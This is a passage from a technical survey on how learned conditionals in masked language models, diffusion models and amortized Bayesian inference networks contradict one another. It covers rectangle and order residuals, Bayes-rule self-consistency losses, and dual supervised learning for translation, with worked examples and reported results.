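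*DUEL* reports scores that show how much the orders disagree in trained models. It compares the average log loss over random orders with the exact log loss under an order that a text generator might use, which takes short blocks from left to right and, within each block, next fills the blank where the model is most confident. If the conditionals were coherent, the two scores would be equal. For the masked diffusion model MDLM, perplexity on web text was 22.98 with random orders and 21.86 with the generator's order. For LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, the perplexities on news were 85.2 and 78.9. These differences are 0.05 and 0.08 nats per word piece, or 50 and 76 nats over a thousand word pieces, so the order greatly changes the probability of a long text.

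A decoding method can distort the output distribution even when the conditionals are coherent. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) notes that consistent conditionals produce the same joint distribution in any order if the generator picks each blank before sampling its word. Low-confidence remasking instead samples a word for every blank and keeps only the word with the highest probability. Suppose two blanks are independent, one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for its two words and the other with 0.5 and 0.5. The conditionals are coherent, but the rule produces the rare word 1% of the time instead of 10%, because that word must be drawn twice to be kept. Filling several blanks at once causes a different error because it treats the words as independent given the visible text. Kim shows that this is harmful even when every conditional is exactly right.

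### Disagreement in masked language models

Masked language models such as BERT can make inconsistent predictions even when only one word is hidden at a time. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, explain this by counting free numbers. A joint distribution over passages of L words from a vocabulary of V has V^L − 1, while the predictions for single hidden words have L × (V^L − V^(L−1)), almost L times as many. A left-to-right model has V^L − 1, so its predictions are always consistent, even before training, but it can be used for fewer queries. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that for large collections of text it is infeasible to estimate the conditionals for another order by sampling from such a model, so comparing orders requires a separate model for each.

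A consistency test of single-word predictions needs four versions of a sentence, such as versions beginning with "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". As in the first section, the predictions for one word give the ratio of the probabilities of two versions that differ only in that word. Changing one word at a time, we can get from "brown cats" to "white dogs" through either "white cats" or "brown dogs". If the predictions come from one joint distribution, the product of the ratios must be the same along both routes. The rectangle residual is the difference between the logarithms of the two products.

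Suppose P(rain given dry) is 0.10 in the garden example. Going from "rain, wet" to "no rain, dry" by changing the weather first gives (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 2.67. Changing the ground first gives (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.1) = 1, so the rectangle residual is 0.98. If P(rain given dry) is 0.04, the rectangle residual is zero, but the two orders in the table above still disagree. This is because the rectangle test covers only conditionals given all the other variables, while the order residual also involves predictions made with both values unknown.

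Young and colleagues applied this test to RoBERTa, a masked language model similar to BERT. They took pairs of neighbouring words from web text, generated alternatives with another model, and assembled 7,431 sets of four. For each set, they computed one of the eight probabilities from the other seven and compared it with RoBERTa's direct estimate. The logarithms differed by an average of 0.84 for the smaller model and 0.79 for the larger, so one probability was typically more than twice the other.

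Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, found residuals of similar size with a different method. They drew 300 rectangles per model from web passages and took the replacement words from the model's 50 most likely predictions. The average residual ranged from 0.64 for the smaller BERT to 0.80 for the larger, with both versions of RoBERTa and the newer ModernBERT in between. For the left-to-right model GPT-2 it was exactly zero, as the counting argument requires. Larger models did not have smaller residuals in this test, and in Young and colleagues' test their residuals were only slightly smaller. The residuals were larger when the two words influenced each other more. That makes sense, because if neither word affected the prediction of the other, the two routes would multiply the same ratios.

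The contradictions also change answers to ordinary questions. Young and colleagues tested UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model that fills in blanks of any length, on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. In one version of each question, the only blank was for the answer. In others, they also blanked out the last few words of the question, or several stretches in the middle, and supplied the missing words as text the model had already produced. Each version contains the same information, so the answer probabilities should not change. But two versions led to different answers 14% of the time on average, even though the researchers kept only subjects in which the model scored above 40%.

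### Combining contradictory answers

Young and colleagues' remedy leaves the network unchanged. They collect up to ten versions of each prediction and choose the answer with the highest probability in any of them, which worked better in pilot experiments than averaging. This often raised accuracy on MMLU and two other benchmarks, and using more versions tended to raise it further. The gain is weak evidence that coherence helps, because combining the answers of several models commonly raises accuracy too, and because the researchers had selected the versions for their accuracy on validation questions. They describe the method as a limited patch and argue that the problem should be addressed in pretraining.

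The correction by Torroba Hennigen and Kim, described in the first section, uses the joint distribution over a pair of words that is nearest to BERT's conditionals. "Nearest" means the smallest total Kullback–Leibler divergence from those conditionals to the joint's own. The same calculation for the garden with P(rain given dry) = 0.10 spreads the correction over all four conditionals:

| | P(rain given wet) | P(rain given dry) | P(wet given rain) | P(wet given no rain) |
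|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's answers | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Nearest joint | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

The researchers compared this joint with three simpler constructions on 1,000 examples from each of two datasets. One hides both words and multiplies the separate predictions. Another multiplies the predictions for each word given the other and rescales the products to add up to one. The third is the pivot formula from the first section. For neighbouring words, the perplexities per word were:

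| Construction | Captions, smaller BERT | Captions, larger BERT | News, smaller BERT | News, larger BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictions | 74.7 | 104.1 | 39.3 | 103.9 |
| Rescaled product | 126.1 | 93.3 | 47.6 | 36.7 |
| Pivot formula | 589.0 | 458.3 | 174.3 | 164.2 |
| Nearest joint | 21.6 | 15.6 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

The pivot formula does badly because it assumes the conditionals are compatible. Its ratios use only some of them, and errors in those carry over directly to the joint. Separate predictions ignore the dependence between neighbouring words, so the nearest joint's large advantage over them doesn't measure the benefit of coherence. Predicting one word given the other is a fairer test. On that test, across random and neighbouring pairs, the nearest joint beat BERT's own conditionals in all four comparisons on captions and lost all four on news.

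This mixed result may arise partly because the fit gives every possible neighbouring word equal weight, including thousands that would make no sense in the sentence. With the smaller BERT and neighbouring words in captions, the joint's divergence from BERT's conditionals averaged 0.018 over the whole vocabulary but 0.181 when the neighbour was the word that actually occurred. The joint therefore stayed closest to BERT in contexts that hardly ever arise. The method also takes too much computation for routine use, because each pair needs more than 28,000 runs of BERT.

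### Penalties on the difference

Adding a coherence penalty during training could make the network more coherent on all later queries, without repeating the computation for each one. Kim proposes a penalty based on the order residual. Training would hide some words of a passage, pick two blanks and a candidate word for each, and compute the probability of the pair in both orders. This takes three forward passes, one with both blanks empty, one with only the first filled, and one with only the second filled. Kim then divides the residual by the sum of the absolute values of its four logarithms and squares the result. For rain with wet ground, the penalty is (0.105 / 2.51)² = 0.0018.

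The division puts common and rare words on a similar scale, but it also lets a network shrink the penalty by lowering all four probabilities while the gap between the orders stays the same. The anchor loss prevents this for words that occur in the data, but it is less effective for candidate words that never appear in that context.

The unsquared residual can also serve as a penalty, because its average over samples from one order is the divergence between the two orders' distributions. The choice of order matters because a combination with almost no probability under the sampled order has little weight in the average, even if it is likely under the other order.

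The marginalization penalty of Liu and colleagues contains the same comparison indirectly. Two of its equations add a and then b to the known variables, and two add b and then a. Subtracting the sum of one pair of equations from the sum of the other cancels the marginal network's outputs and leaves the order residual. But the penalty can make the orders agree only when it also updates the conditionals, as in training from an energy function.

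Kim warns that too strong a penalty could suppress useful asymmetries in language. The penalty would not harm a perfect network, but one with limited capacity might predict well from left to right and badly from scattered words. A symmetric penalty could then pull its good predictions towards the bad ones. Kim therefore suggests applying the penalty only to predictions for groups of words that the model is meant to fill in together.

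Researchers have tested few losses of this kind at scale. Kim proposes the penalty without testing it, and neither Young and colleagues nor Torroba Hennigen and Kim trained a language model with one. It is therefore unknown whether such a penalty would reduce contradictions in a large language model, or how much it would lower accuracy.

Image generation offers a tested relative. *CoInD* (2025) trains diffusion models, which turn random noise into images step by step, to combine attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing glasses". Its loss compares the conditional for both attributes with the one that the single-attribute conditionals imply:

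p(image given c₁, c₂) ∝ p(image given c₁) × p(image given c₂) / p(image).

*Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) describes the loss as a distance between the two sides. Training controls this distance through an upper bound based on scores. A score is the gradient of a log probability with respect to the image, and diffusion models learn it directly. The unknown constant of proportionality disappears from the gradient, so the loss can compare the two sides without computing any probabilities.

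This equation holds only if the attributes are independent of each other once the image is known. When they aren't, the loss penalizes even a coherent model and pulls it away from the data. An order penalty doesn't require this independence assumption.

### Marginal consistency in guided diffusion

In *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model*, Galashov, Pokle and colleagues (2025) tried to use the sum rule itself as a loss. Their diffusion models predict a clean image from a noisy one, with or without a prompt. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions by an adjustable weight, which usually makes images match the prompt better but can distort their overall distribution. The researchers froze the diffusion model and trained a small network to choose the weight for each prompt and noise level.

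The marginal-consistency condition applies when noise is added to real images up to a high level and the guided model then removes part of it. The results should have the same distribution as real images with noise added directly to the lower level. To compare the two groups of samples, the loss takes the average distance between samples from different groups and subtracts half the average distance within each group. The result is zero when the distributions match.

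The researchers tried three versions:

- **All images pooled.** This is the sum rule over images and prompts, and it did not work in practice. They suspected that the gradient was too noisy.
- **One prompt at a time.** This version compares only images that share a prompt. It should have had less noise, but it also gave poor results, and they again suspected the variance of the gradient.
- **One image at a time.** This version compares noisy copies of a single image with partly denoised copies of the same image. It worked well.

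The successful version is stricter than the sum rule, because if every image satisfied it, averaging over images would give the pooled condition. But even an ideal denoiser violates it, since heavy noise erases details and many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. Its success is therefore not evidence that enforcing a law of probability works. The training is closer to ordinary supervised training, because every comparison uses a real image and its prompt.

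The learned weights improved the images. Galashov and colleagues measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, FID was 4.46 without guidance, 2.11 with the best hand-tuned schedule and 1.99 with learned weights. On captioned photographs, it was 24.7 without guidance, 31.2 with a strong constant weight and 18.0 with learned weights, although the images made with the constant weight matched the captions more closely. Training also worked better when the gaps between noise levels were about ten times as large as the steps used to generate images. The researchers suggest that larger gaps give a more stable and informative gradient.

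### Choosing one order or one score

Other researchers accept that orders disagree and look for a good one. Hong, Lee and Ye (2026), in *Unifying Masked Diffusion Models with Various Generation Orders and Beyond*, train the network and its generation order together, so that the order can depend on the text so far. Their model outperformed several other discrete diffusion models on language benchmarks. This approach is sensible for generating text, since each passage needs only one order. It does not help someone who needs several related probabilities from the same network, because the conditionals that the chosen order doesn't use can still contradict the ones it does.

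*Diffusion-free Score Matching for Exact Conditional Sampling* (2026) instead derives every conditional from a single score. The score of a conditional is the part of the joint score that belongs to the unknown pixels, so one learned function covers every mask. The conditionals are exactly consistent if the network learns the score exactly. The method filled in missing regions of small CIFAR-10 photographs better than a diffusion model trained directly on masked images, and on a dataset of faces it did nearly as well as such a model. It was worse than ordinary diffusion models at generating whole CIFAR-10 images.

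The paper also describes a coherence check for images with too many possible values to list. The check repeatedly erases part of each sample and refills it from the model's conditionals. If the conditionals all come from one joint distribution, the refilled samples keep that distribution and their FID stays the same. A steady change in FID would show that the conditionals contradict each other. The masked diffusion model is not guaranteed to pass, though the paper notes that inconsistent conditionals can still fill in images well.

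## Bayes-rule agreement when the forward model is known

A penalty on generation order compares learned answers with each other, so a network can satisfy it with answers that agree but are all wrong. In many scientific problems, researchers already have a formula for part of the joint distribution, which provides a firmer standard. If they knew the position of a hidden transmitter, for example, they could calculate the signal strength and noise to expect at each receiver.

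A forward model, or likelihood, p(x given θ), gives the probability of data x when the hidden parameters are θ. The prior, p(θ), gives the probability of the parameters before any data are observed. Researchers usually want the reverse conditional, the posterior p(θ given x), which by Bayes' rule is p(θ) p(x given θ) / p(x).

The numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to compute. The denominator, the marginal likelihood, averages the likelihood over all parameter values, and with several continuous parameters this integral rarely has a formula. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids the integral by drawing posterior samples in a long random walk, but it must be rerun for each new dataset. Amortized Bayesian inference instead trains a network, q(θ | x), that outputs the posterior in a single pass. Ordinary training draws θ from the prior, simulates x from the likelihood, and adjusts the network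 to assign high probability to the θ that produced x.

This training uses the likelihood only to generate examples. *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) introduced a consistency penalty that also uses the likelihood's numerical value.

### One marginal likelihood for every parameter value

Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

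p(x) = p(θ) p(x given θ) / p(θ given x).

Bayes' rule can be written as p(x) = p(θ) p(x | θ) / p(θ | x). The left side does not contain θ, so the ratio on the right has the same value for every θ. If the network's estimate q(θ | x) replaces the exact posterior in the denominator, the ratio may vary with θ. The prior and the likelihood are exact, so any variation must come from an error in q(θ | x).

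In the garden example, suppose the gardener knows that P(rain) = 0.3, P(wet given rain) = 0.9 and P(wet given no rain) = 0.2. The network estimates only P(rain given wet), which it puts at 0.6. The ratio is 0.3 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.45 for rain and 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.35 for no rain. Both should equal P(wet), but they differ, so we can tell that the network's estimate is wrong without knowing P(wet). With the correct estimate, about 0.66, both ratios are 0.41.

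The same check works for continuous parameters. Let N(m, v) denote a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Suppose that θ has the prior N(0, 1), that x given θ follows N(θ, 1), and that we observe x = 2. The true posterior is N(1, 1/2). Its mean is halfway between the prior mean and the observation because the prior and the likelihood have equal variance. Suppose the network outputs N(1, 1), which has the correct mean but twice the correct variance.

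| θ | Prior × likelihood | True posterior density | Ratio | Network's density | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0215 | 0.208 | 0.104 | 0.242 | 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.0585 | 0.564 | 0.104 | 0.399 | 0.147 |
| 2 | 0.0215 | 0.208 | 0.104 | 0.242 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.010 | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.020 |

The logarithm of prior times likelihood is a constant minus (θ − 1)², and the logarithm of the network's density is a constant minus (θ − 1)²/2. The log ratio is therefore a constant minus (θ − 1)²/2. If θ is sampled from the network's density, (θ − 1)² is the square of a standard normal variable and has a variance of 2. Halving it divides the variance by four, so the log ratio has a variance of 0.5. For the correct posterior, the quadratic terms cancel and the variance is zero.

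### The variance loss

The most direct penalty would be the squared difference between the log ratio and ln p(x), but computing p(x) requires the integral that amortization is supposed to avoid. Schmitt and colleagues therefore considered minimizing the ordinary loss subject to the constraint that the ratios at K parameter values are equal. To avoid computing p(x), they split this into constraints that each compare one ratio with the next. Each constraint has its own adjustable weight, a Lagrange multiplier.

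They rejected this version because such relative constraints are notoriously hard to optimize and they wanted a method that scales. Ten parameter values for each of 1,024 datasets would produce 9,216 constraints. A real network may be unable to satisfy them all exactly, but a penalty can still reduce the violations.

Their loss for a dataset x is

variance loss = Var over θ of [ln p(θ) + ln p(x given θ) − ln q(θ given x)].

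The unknown ln p(x) drops out because adding a constant doesn't change a variance. The variance also equals half the average squared difference between the log ratios at two independent draws, θ₁ and θ₂. Each difference is the residual of an identity that does not involve p(x):

p(θ₁) p(x given θ₁) q(θ₂ given x) = p(θ₂) p(x given θ₂) q(θ₁ given x).

The variance loss is thus half an average squared residual, like the other penalties, and its queries are pairs of parameter values. In the garden example, the residual for rain and no rain is ln(0.45 / 0.35) = 0.25. Two draws from the network's answer differ with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the loss is ½ × 0.48 × 0.25² = 0.015.

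For each simulated pair (θ, x), the algorithm has five steps:

1. Compute the ordinary loss, −ln q(θ given x).
2. Draw K new parameter values from a proposal distribution, normally the network's current answer for x.
3. For each new value, add the log prior and the log likelihood and subtract the network's log density.
4. Compute the variance of the K results.
5. Multiply the variance by λ, add it to the ordinary loss, and adjust the network to reduce the total.

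Only the first step uses the θ that generated x, so the next three work equally well for a real measurement whose parameters are unknown. The ordinary loss uses one parameter value that could have produced the data, while the variance loss compares the network's density with the exact shape of the posterior at K values.

The third step requires computing the network's density quickly. Schmitt and colleagues use normalizing flows, which turn simple random noise into parameter values through a chain of invertible transformations, so one pass through the network gives the density at any parameter value. Diffusion and flow-matching models are less practical here because computing their densities requires numerical integration.

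A poor initial answer can make the variance loss very large. In the normal example, the answer N(−5, 1) has a variance loss of 144.5, while its ordinary loss averages about 19 over the true posterior. Schmitt and colleagues therefore start with λ = 0 and turn on the penalty once training on the ordinary loss has produced a reasonable approximation.

### Why a loss of zero requires the true posterior

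The garden network in the first section could satisfy every rule by outputting 0.5 for all five questions. That doesn't work when the prior and likelihood are known. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) proved in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* that the variance loss is strictly proper, so only the true posterior minimizes it.

Suppose the loss is zero for some x. The ratio must then equal a constant, A, wherever the posterior is positive, so

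q(θ given x) = p(θ) p(x given θ) / A.

We integrate both sides over θ. The left side gives 1, because q is a probability distribution. The right side gives p(x) / A, because the integral of prior times likelihood is the marginal likelihood. Hence A = p(x), and q is exactly the posterior. Conversely, if q is the true posterior, the ratio is constant and the loss is zero.

The marginal network of Liu and colleagues could inflate its outputs because nothing forced them to add up to one. A flow's density, by contrast, always integrates to one, so the constant has only one possible value. The known likelihood matters as much as this normalization, because a network that learned both the likelihood and the posterior could make them agree without either being right.

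The proof also requires the draws of θ to cover the whole posterior. Suppose the posterior has two equal, separate peaks, and the network matches the shape of one but gives the other zero probability. The network's density on the first peak is then twice the true density. If θ is drawn from the network, the ratio equals p(x) / 2 at every draw, so its variance is zero even though the network misses half of the posterior.

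The argument applies to each x separately, regardless of its source or probability. If training averages the loss over several datasets, the average is zero only when the posterior is correct for all of them. Researchers can therefore use simulated data, real measurements or any other unlabeled data. Their choice determines the values of x at which the loss corrects the network, but the target is still the posterior implied by the prior and likelihood. For x outside the training data, accuracy depends on how well the network generalizes.

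For this reason, Mishra and colleagues say the loss is not a regularizer. Regularization introduces some bias to gain stability. In the normal example, penalizing the squared mean of the network's answer would pull that mean below 1, however small the penalty's weight. The ordinary loss and the variance loss are both minimized at N(1, 1/2), so their sum is too. Some other methods for robust inference do change the target. For example, some align the features of real data with those of simulated data, so the network computes a posterior for an altered observation.

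This argument assumes that the network can represent every posterior exactly. If it could output only a single normal distribution, the ordinary loss would favour a broad one that covers both peaks of a two-peaked posterior, whereas the variance loss could favour a narrow one around a single peak. The weight λ would then affect the learned posterior as well as the stability of training.

Strict properness allows the anchor loss to be removed once it has produced a reasonable starting point. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) first trained on simulations with the ordinary loss, then on unlabeled real data with the variance loss alone. This improved the posteriors for the new data. But when several datasets arrived in sequence, training on the latest one could worsen the posteriors for earlier ones, because the loss no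 longer covered them. Replaying a few old observations reduced this effect.

### The true posterior of a wrong model

The "true posterior" here is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for the specified prior and likelihood. Mishra and colleagues also call it the analytic posterior. It can describe reality poorly if the statistical model is wrong.

Suppose that x = 20 in the normal example. The model's posterior is N(10, 1/2), and the variance loss trains the network to return it. If a faulty instrument produced the measurement with a noise variance of 100 instead of 1, the posterior under the correct likelihood would be about N(0.2, 0.99), because such a noisy measurement provides little information about θ. A network that returned N(10, 1/2) would still have a variance loss of zero, but it would place nearly all its probability far from the likely values of θ.

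Mishra and colleagues call a model misspecified when the distribution of real data differs from the p(x) that the model implies. A network trained on simulations from such a model can then be given data unlike anything in its training set, and its estimate may be far from even the misspecified model's posterior. The same can happen with a correct model if there are too few simulations to cover the possible data. In both cases, the variance loss can correct the network's error but not errors in the prior or the likelihood.

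The marginal likelihood can still reveal the problem. For x = 20, an accurate network's log ratio is about −101 under the original model and −5.2 under a model with the larger noise variance. Researchers who had thought of the second model could therefore see that it explains the measurement far better. The variance loss discards this information because it removes the constant.

### What a small loss says about the error

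In practice, training stops before the loss reaches zero, so the size of the remaining error matters. Köthe (2023), in *A Review of Change of Variable Formulas for Generative Modeling*, related it to the variance of the ratio itself, without the logarithm:

KL(network's answer, true posterior) ≈ Var[ratio] / (2 p(x)²).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Both it and the variance are averages over draws from the network's estimated posterior. The formula keeps only the second-order term of an expansion, so it is accurate when the ratio stays close to p(x). Köthe proposed the formula as a check on whether a trained model is consistent. Schmitt and colleagues used it to motivate their loss, but averaged over the true posterior instead. The two versions agree when the estimated posterior is close to the true one.

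A very small network density in the denominator can make the ratio explode, which is why the training loss uses logarithms. The normal example with x = 2 is simple enough to compute all three quantities exactly:

| Network's answer | Variance loss | KL divergence | Köthe's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1, 0.5), the true posterior | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N(1, 0.55) | 0.005 | 0.0023 | 0.0021 |
| N(1, 0.25) | 0.125 | 0.097 | infinite |
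| N(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| N(1.45, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

For the nearly correct answer, half the variance loss and Köthe's approximation are both close to the KL divergence. For the overconfident answer N(1, 0.25), the divergence is moderate, but the approximation is infinite because the ratio grows too quickly in the tails. The variance loss stays finite but ranks the last two answers in the wrong order, since N(1.45, 0.5) has the smaller loss and the larger divergence. Schmitt and colleagues prove that their loss and the variance in Köthe's formula agree at zero, which does not guarantee that they rank imperfect answers the same way.

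This is less worrying for training because of a result in *VarGrad*. Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020) studied half the variance of the log ratio as a loss for fitting a posterior. They proved that its gradient equals the gradient of the KL divergence if the draws come from the network's current answer and the gradient calculation treats them as fixed. At N(1, 1), for example, widening the network's answer slightly increases both half the variance and the KL divergence at a rate of 0.5 per unit of variance. If the draws changed with the network, half the variance would increase at a rate of 1. With fixed draws, each update therefore reduces the KL divergence on average, even though the loss can rank two answers wrongly.

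Variational inference, a standard method for approximating posteriors, reduces the same divergence by maximizing the average log ratio. This average falls short of ln p(x) by the KL divergence. For N(1, 1) the average is −2.42 and ln p(x) is −2.27, which gives the 0.15 in the table. The variance loss is a convenient way to estimate the gradient because every draw has the same log ratio at the true posterior, so random sampling adds no noise to the update there. *Improved sampling via learned diffusions* (2023) proves the corresponding result for diffusion samplers, whose target distribution is known only up to a constant.

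*Rethinking Losses for Diffusion Bridge Samplers* (Sanokowski, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) shows that the equality of gradients fails for diffusion bridges, where training also changes the process that the loss compares the sampler to, and when the amount of noise is learnable. In the paper's experiments on diffusion bridges, minimizing the KL divergence directly worked consistently better than minimizing the log-variance loss.

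### Results on familiar data

Schmitt and colleagues tested the loss on two problems with known likelihoods, using new datasets from the simulator that produced the training data. In the first problem, the parameter θ is a point in the plane, and each dataset contains ten observations, each scattered around either θ or −θ with equal probability. θ and −θ give the data the same likelihood, so the posterior has two symmetrical peaks when the two values are far enough apart.

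The researchers trained identical networks with and without the self-consistency loss on between 256 and 4,096 simulated datasets. They trained for 35 passes through the data, applying the loss in the last 30 with K = 10 draws per dataset. They measured accuracy by the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of samples that is zero in theory when their distributions match. On 100 new datasets, the networks trained with the loss were closer to the true posterior at every training size, especially the smaller ones. With 1,024 simulations, the network trained without the loss did reasonably well for some parameters and very badly for others, while the network trained with it did well for all of them.

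Both kinds of network passed a calibration test, which checks whether, for example, 90% intervals contain the true parameter 90% of the time across many simulations. But a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would also pass, because the simulated parameters are drawn from the prior. The discrepancy from the true posterior is therefore more informative here.

The second problem is to locate a hidden source in the plane from 30 noisy measurements of its signal, which weakens with the square of the distance. Schmitt and colleagues compared the networks' posteriors for 1,000 new datasets with reference posteriors from MCMC. With 1,024 training simulations, the average discrepancy was 0.39 without the self-consistency loss and between 0.27 and 0.32 with it, across six values of K from 5 to 500. Larger values of K brought no clear benefit. With the loss and 4,096 simulations,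 the discrepancy fell to between 0.20 and 0.23.

The improvement at 1,024 simulations is large compared with the standard errors of about 0.02, but those errors reflect variation between test datasets, not between repeated training runs.

The comparison also fixes the number of simulations but not the amount of computation. With K = 10 and the penalty active for about 28 of the 35 passes, training on 1,024 datasets requires about 287,000 likelihood evaluations. Each evaluation computes the expected signal at the 30 measurement points, as a new simulation would. In this example, the same amount of computation could have generated far more training data. The loss has a clearer advantage when the simulated datasets are fixed, when simulation is much slower than evaluating the likelihood, or when the unlabeled data come from real measurements that the simulator rarely reproduces.

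A more accurate posterior also gives a more accurate marginal likelihood, which researchers use to compare statistical models. In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) estimated the marginal likelihood by averaging the log ratio over draws from the network's estimated posterior. They tested this on a model with 20 unknown means and 100 observations per dataset. For data typical of the model, the estimates were already highly accurate without the variance loss, and adding it improved them consistently. The gains were much larger on data far from the simulations.

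A known likelihood can also improve the network's estimates after training. Importance sampling draws parameter values from the network's posterior and weights each one by the same ratio, prior times likelihood divided by the network's density. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that the weighted samples approach the exact posterior as their number grows, and that the average weight estimates p(x). In the normal example, 1,000 draws from the network's inexact posterior, N(1, 1), would estimate ln p(x) with a standard error of 0.012.

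Importance sampling needs new likelihood evaluations for every dataset, whereas the variance loss needs them only during training, so later queries are as fast as before. The loss does not guarantee that a finite network's answer will be exact. Mishra and colleagues note that importance sampling often fails when the network's posterior is far from the true one, because the draws miss the important parameter values. They expect importance sampling to work better after training with the variance loss, which brings the two posteriors closer.

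## Bayes-rule agreement when both directions are learned

Many scientific models have no likelihood formula. They exist only as simulators, programs that generate data from parameters. An epidemic simulator can turn an infection rate into weekly case counts, for example, but computing the probability of particular counts would mean summing over every possible history of who infected whom. Researchers can then train a second network, q(x | θ), to estimate the likelihood from simulated pairs of parameters and data. Schmitt and colleagues put this estimate into the variance loss in place of the formula:

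variance loss = Var over θ of [ln p(θ) + ln q(x given θ) − ln q(θ given x)].

Only the true posterior makes the Bayes-rule consistency loss zero when the likelihood is known, but if the likelihood is also learned, the loss can be zero when the two networks' estimates satisfy Bayes' rule together but are wrong.

### Coherent answers that carry no information

Suppose the loss is zero for some x. As in the earlier proof, the posterior network must then equal p(θ) q(x given θ) / A, but A is now the average of the learned likelihood over the prior. The network therefore gives the exact posterior under the learned likelihood, whether or not that likelihood resembles the simulator. Mishra and colleagues point out that every such pair of networks minimizes the loss, so the loss is no longer strictly proper. In their extreme example, the posterior equals the prior and the likelihood is flat, with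 the same value for every θ.

In the garden, suppose the gardener knows only that P(rain) = 0.3, and the networks estimate the rest. Each row below has a variance loss of zero, for both wet and dry ground:

| | P(wet given rain) | P(wet given no rain) | P(rain given wet) | P(rain given dry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Flat likelihood | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
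| Reversed likelihood | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

With the flat likelihood, the ratio for wet ground is 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.5 for rain and 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.5 for no rain. These answers fit a joint distribution in which rain and wet ground are independent. In the last row, wet ground is less likely when it rains. Each row of the table has four free numbers, and the loss imposes two equations, one for wet ground and one for dry. That leaves two numbers free, which is enough to choose any likelihood.

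Something else has to determine those two numbers. Schmitt and colleagues keep an ordinary log loss for each network:

total loss = average of [−ln q(θ given x) − ln q(x given θ)] + λ × average variance loss.

The two log losses tie the networks to the training data. When data is limited, the networks make different errors, and the penalty rules out pairs of estimates that contradict each other under Bayes' rule. Schmitt and colleagues argue that this leaves fewer solutions that training on the log losses could reach.

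### Dual supervised learning

Researchers in machine translation had used this combination several years earlier. Xia, Qin and colleagues (2017), in *Dual Supervised Learning*, trained two translation networks together, one for each direction. If x is an English sentence and y its French translation, the penalty is the squared residual of the product rule:

duality loss = [ln p(x) + ln p(y given x) − ln p(y) − ln p(x given y)]².

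Separately trained language models supplied p(x) and p(y) and stayed fixed. Every sentence pair also contributed an ordinary translation loss in each direction, so the penalty was applied only to labeled examples.

The same method applies to any two tasks that swap inputs and outputs. Xia and colleagues paired image classification with generating an image of a given class. They also paired judging the sentiment of a film review with writing a review of a given sentiment.

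| Task | Measure | Separate training | With duality loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | BLEU (higher is better) | 29.92 | 31.99 |
| French to English | BLEU | 27.49 | 28.35 |
| English to German | BLEU | 16.54 | 17.91 |
| German to English | BLEU | 20.69 | 20.81 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 images | Error | 6.43% | 5.40% |
| Generating CIFAR-10 images | Bits per pixel value | 2.94 | 2.93 |
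| Classifying film reviews | Error | 10.10% | 9.20% |
| Writing film reviews | Perplexity | 59.19 | 58.78 |

BLEU measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. The generators improved little. For reviews, Xia and colleagues suggest this is because a positive or negative label carries at most one bit of information, so it can't help much in predicting a whole text. Most of these runs started from networks that had already completed ordinary training. The additional training may explain some of the gains, but not all of them, because two review networks trained together from random starting points still reached an error of 9.50%.

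The networks became only slightly more coherent. For English and French, the duality loss on test sentences fell by 5%, from 1,545.68 to 1,468.28. If these figures are averages per sentence pair, the typical residual fell from 39.3 to 38.3 nats, and the two calculations of a pair's joint probability would still typically differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁶.

Because the language models were imperfect, even two perfect translators would have a nonzero residual, equal to the difference between the language models' errors in log probability. Zero was therefore the wrong target, and a strong penalty would push the translators to compensate for those errors. Xia and colleagues obtained the best translations with a penalty weight of 0.01.

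Even at that weight, the penalty can change training considerably. Its gradient for one direction is 2λ times the residual, multiplied by the gradient of that direction's log probability. If the ordinary loss is the log loss of the whole sentence, a residual of 39 changes the pair's influence to about 0.2 times its usual value for one network and about 1.8 times for the other. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving more weight to sentences that are unusually hard for one network, rather than from coherence itself.

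Microsoft's system in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) used the duality loss on translated pairs. For untranslated text, it translated each sentence into the other language and back, then penalized any difference from the original. This round-trip method also has coherent but wrong solutions. If both networks swap the words for "cat" and "dog", the round trip still returns the original sentence. A theoretical analysis in *Dual Learning* (2020) likewise includes an undesired case that the method doesn't detect.

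### Results with a learned likelihood

Schmitt and colleagues tested the learned-likelihood version on two moons, a standard benchmark whose posterior consists of two separate crescents. They trained the networks five times at each of several training-set sizes and used ten parameter draws per dataset to compute the penalty. With 512 simulations and the penalty, the estimated posteriors were about as close to the true ones as with 4,096 simulations and no penalty. The best and worst of the five runs were also nearly equal in accuracy with the penalty, whereas accuracy varied between runs without it.

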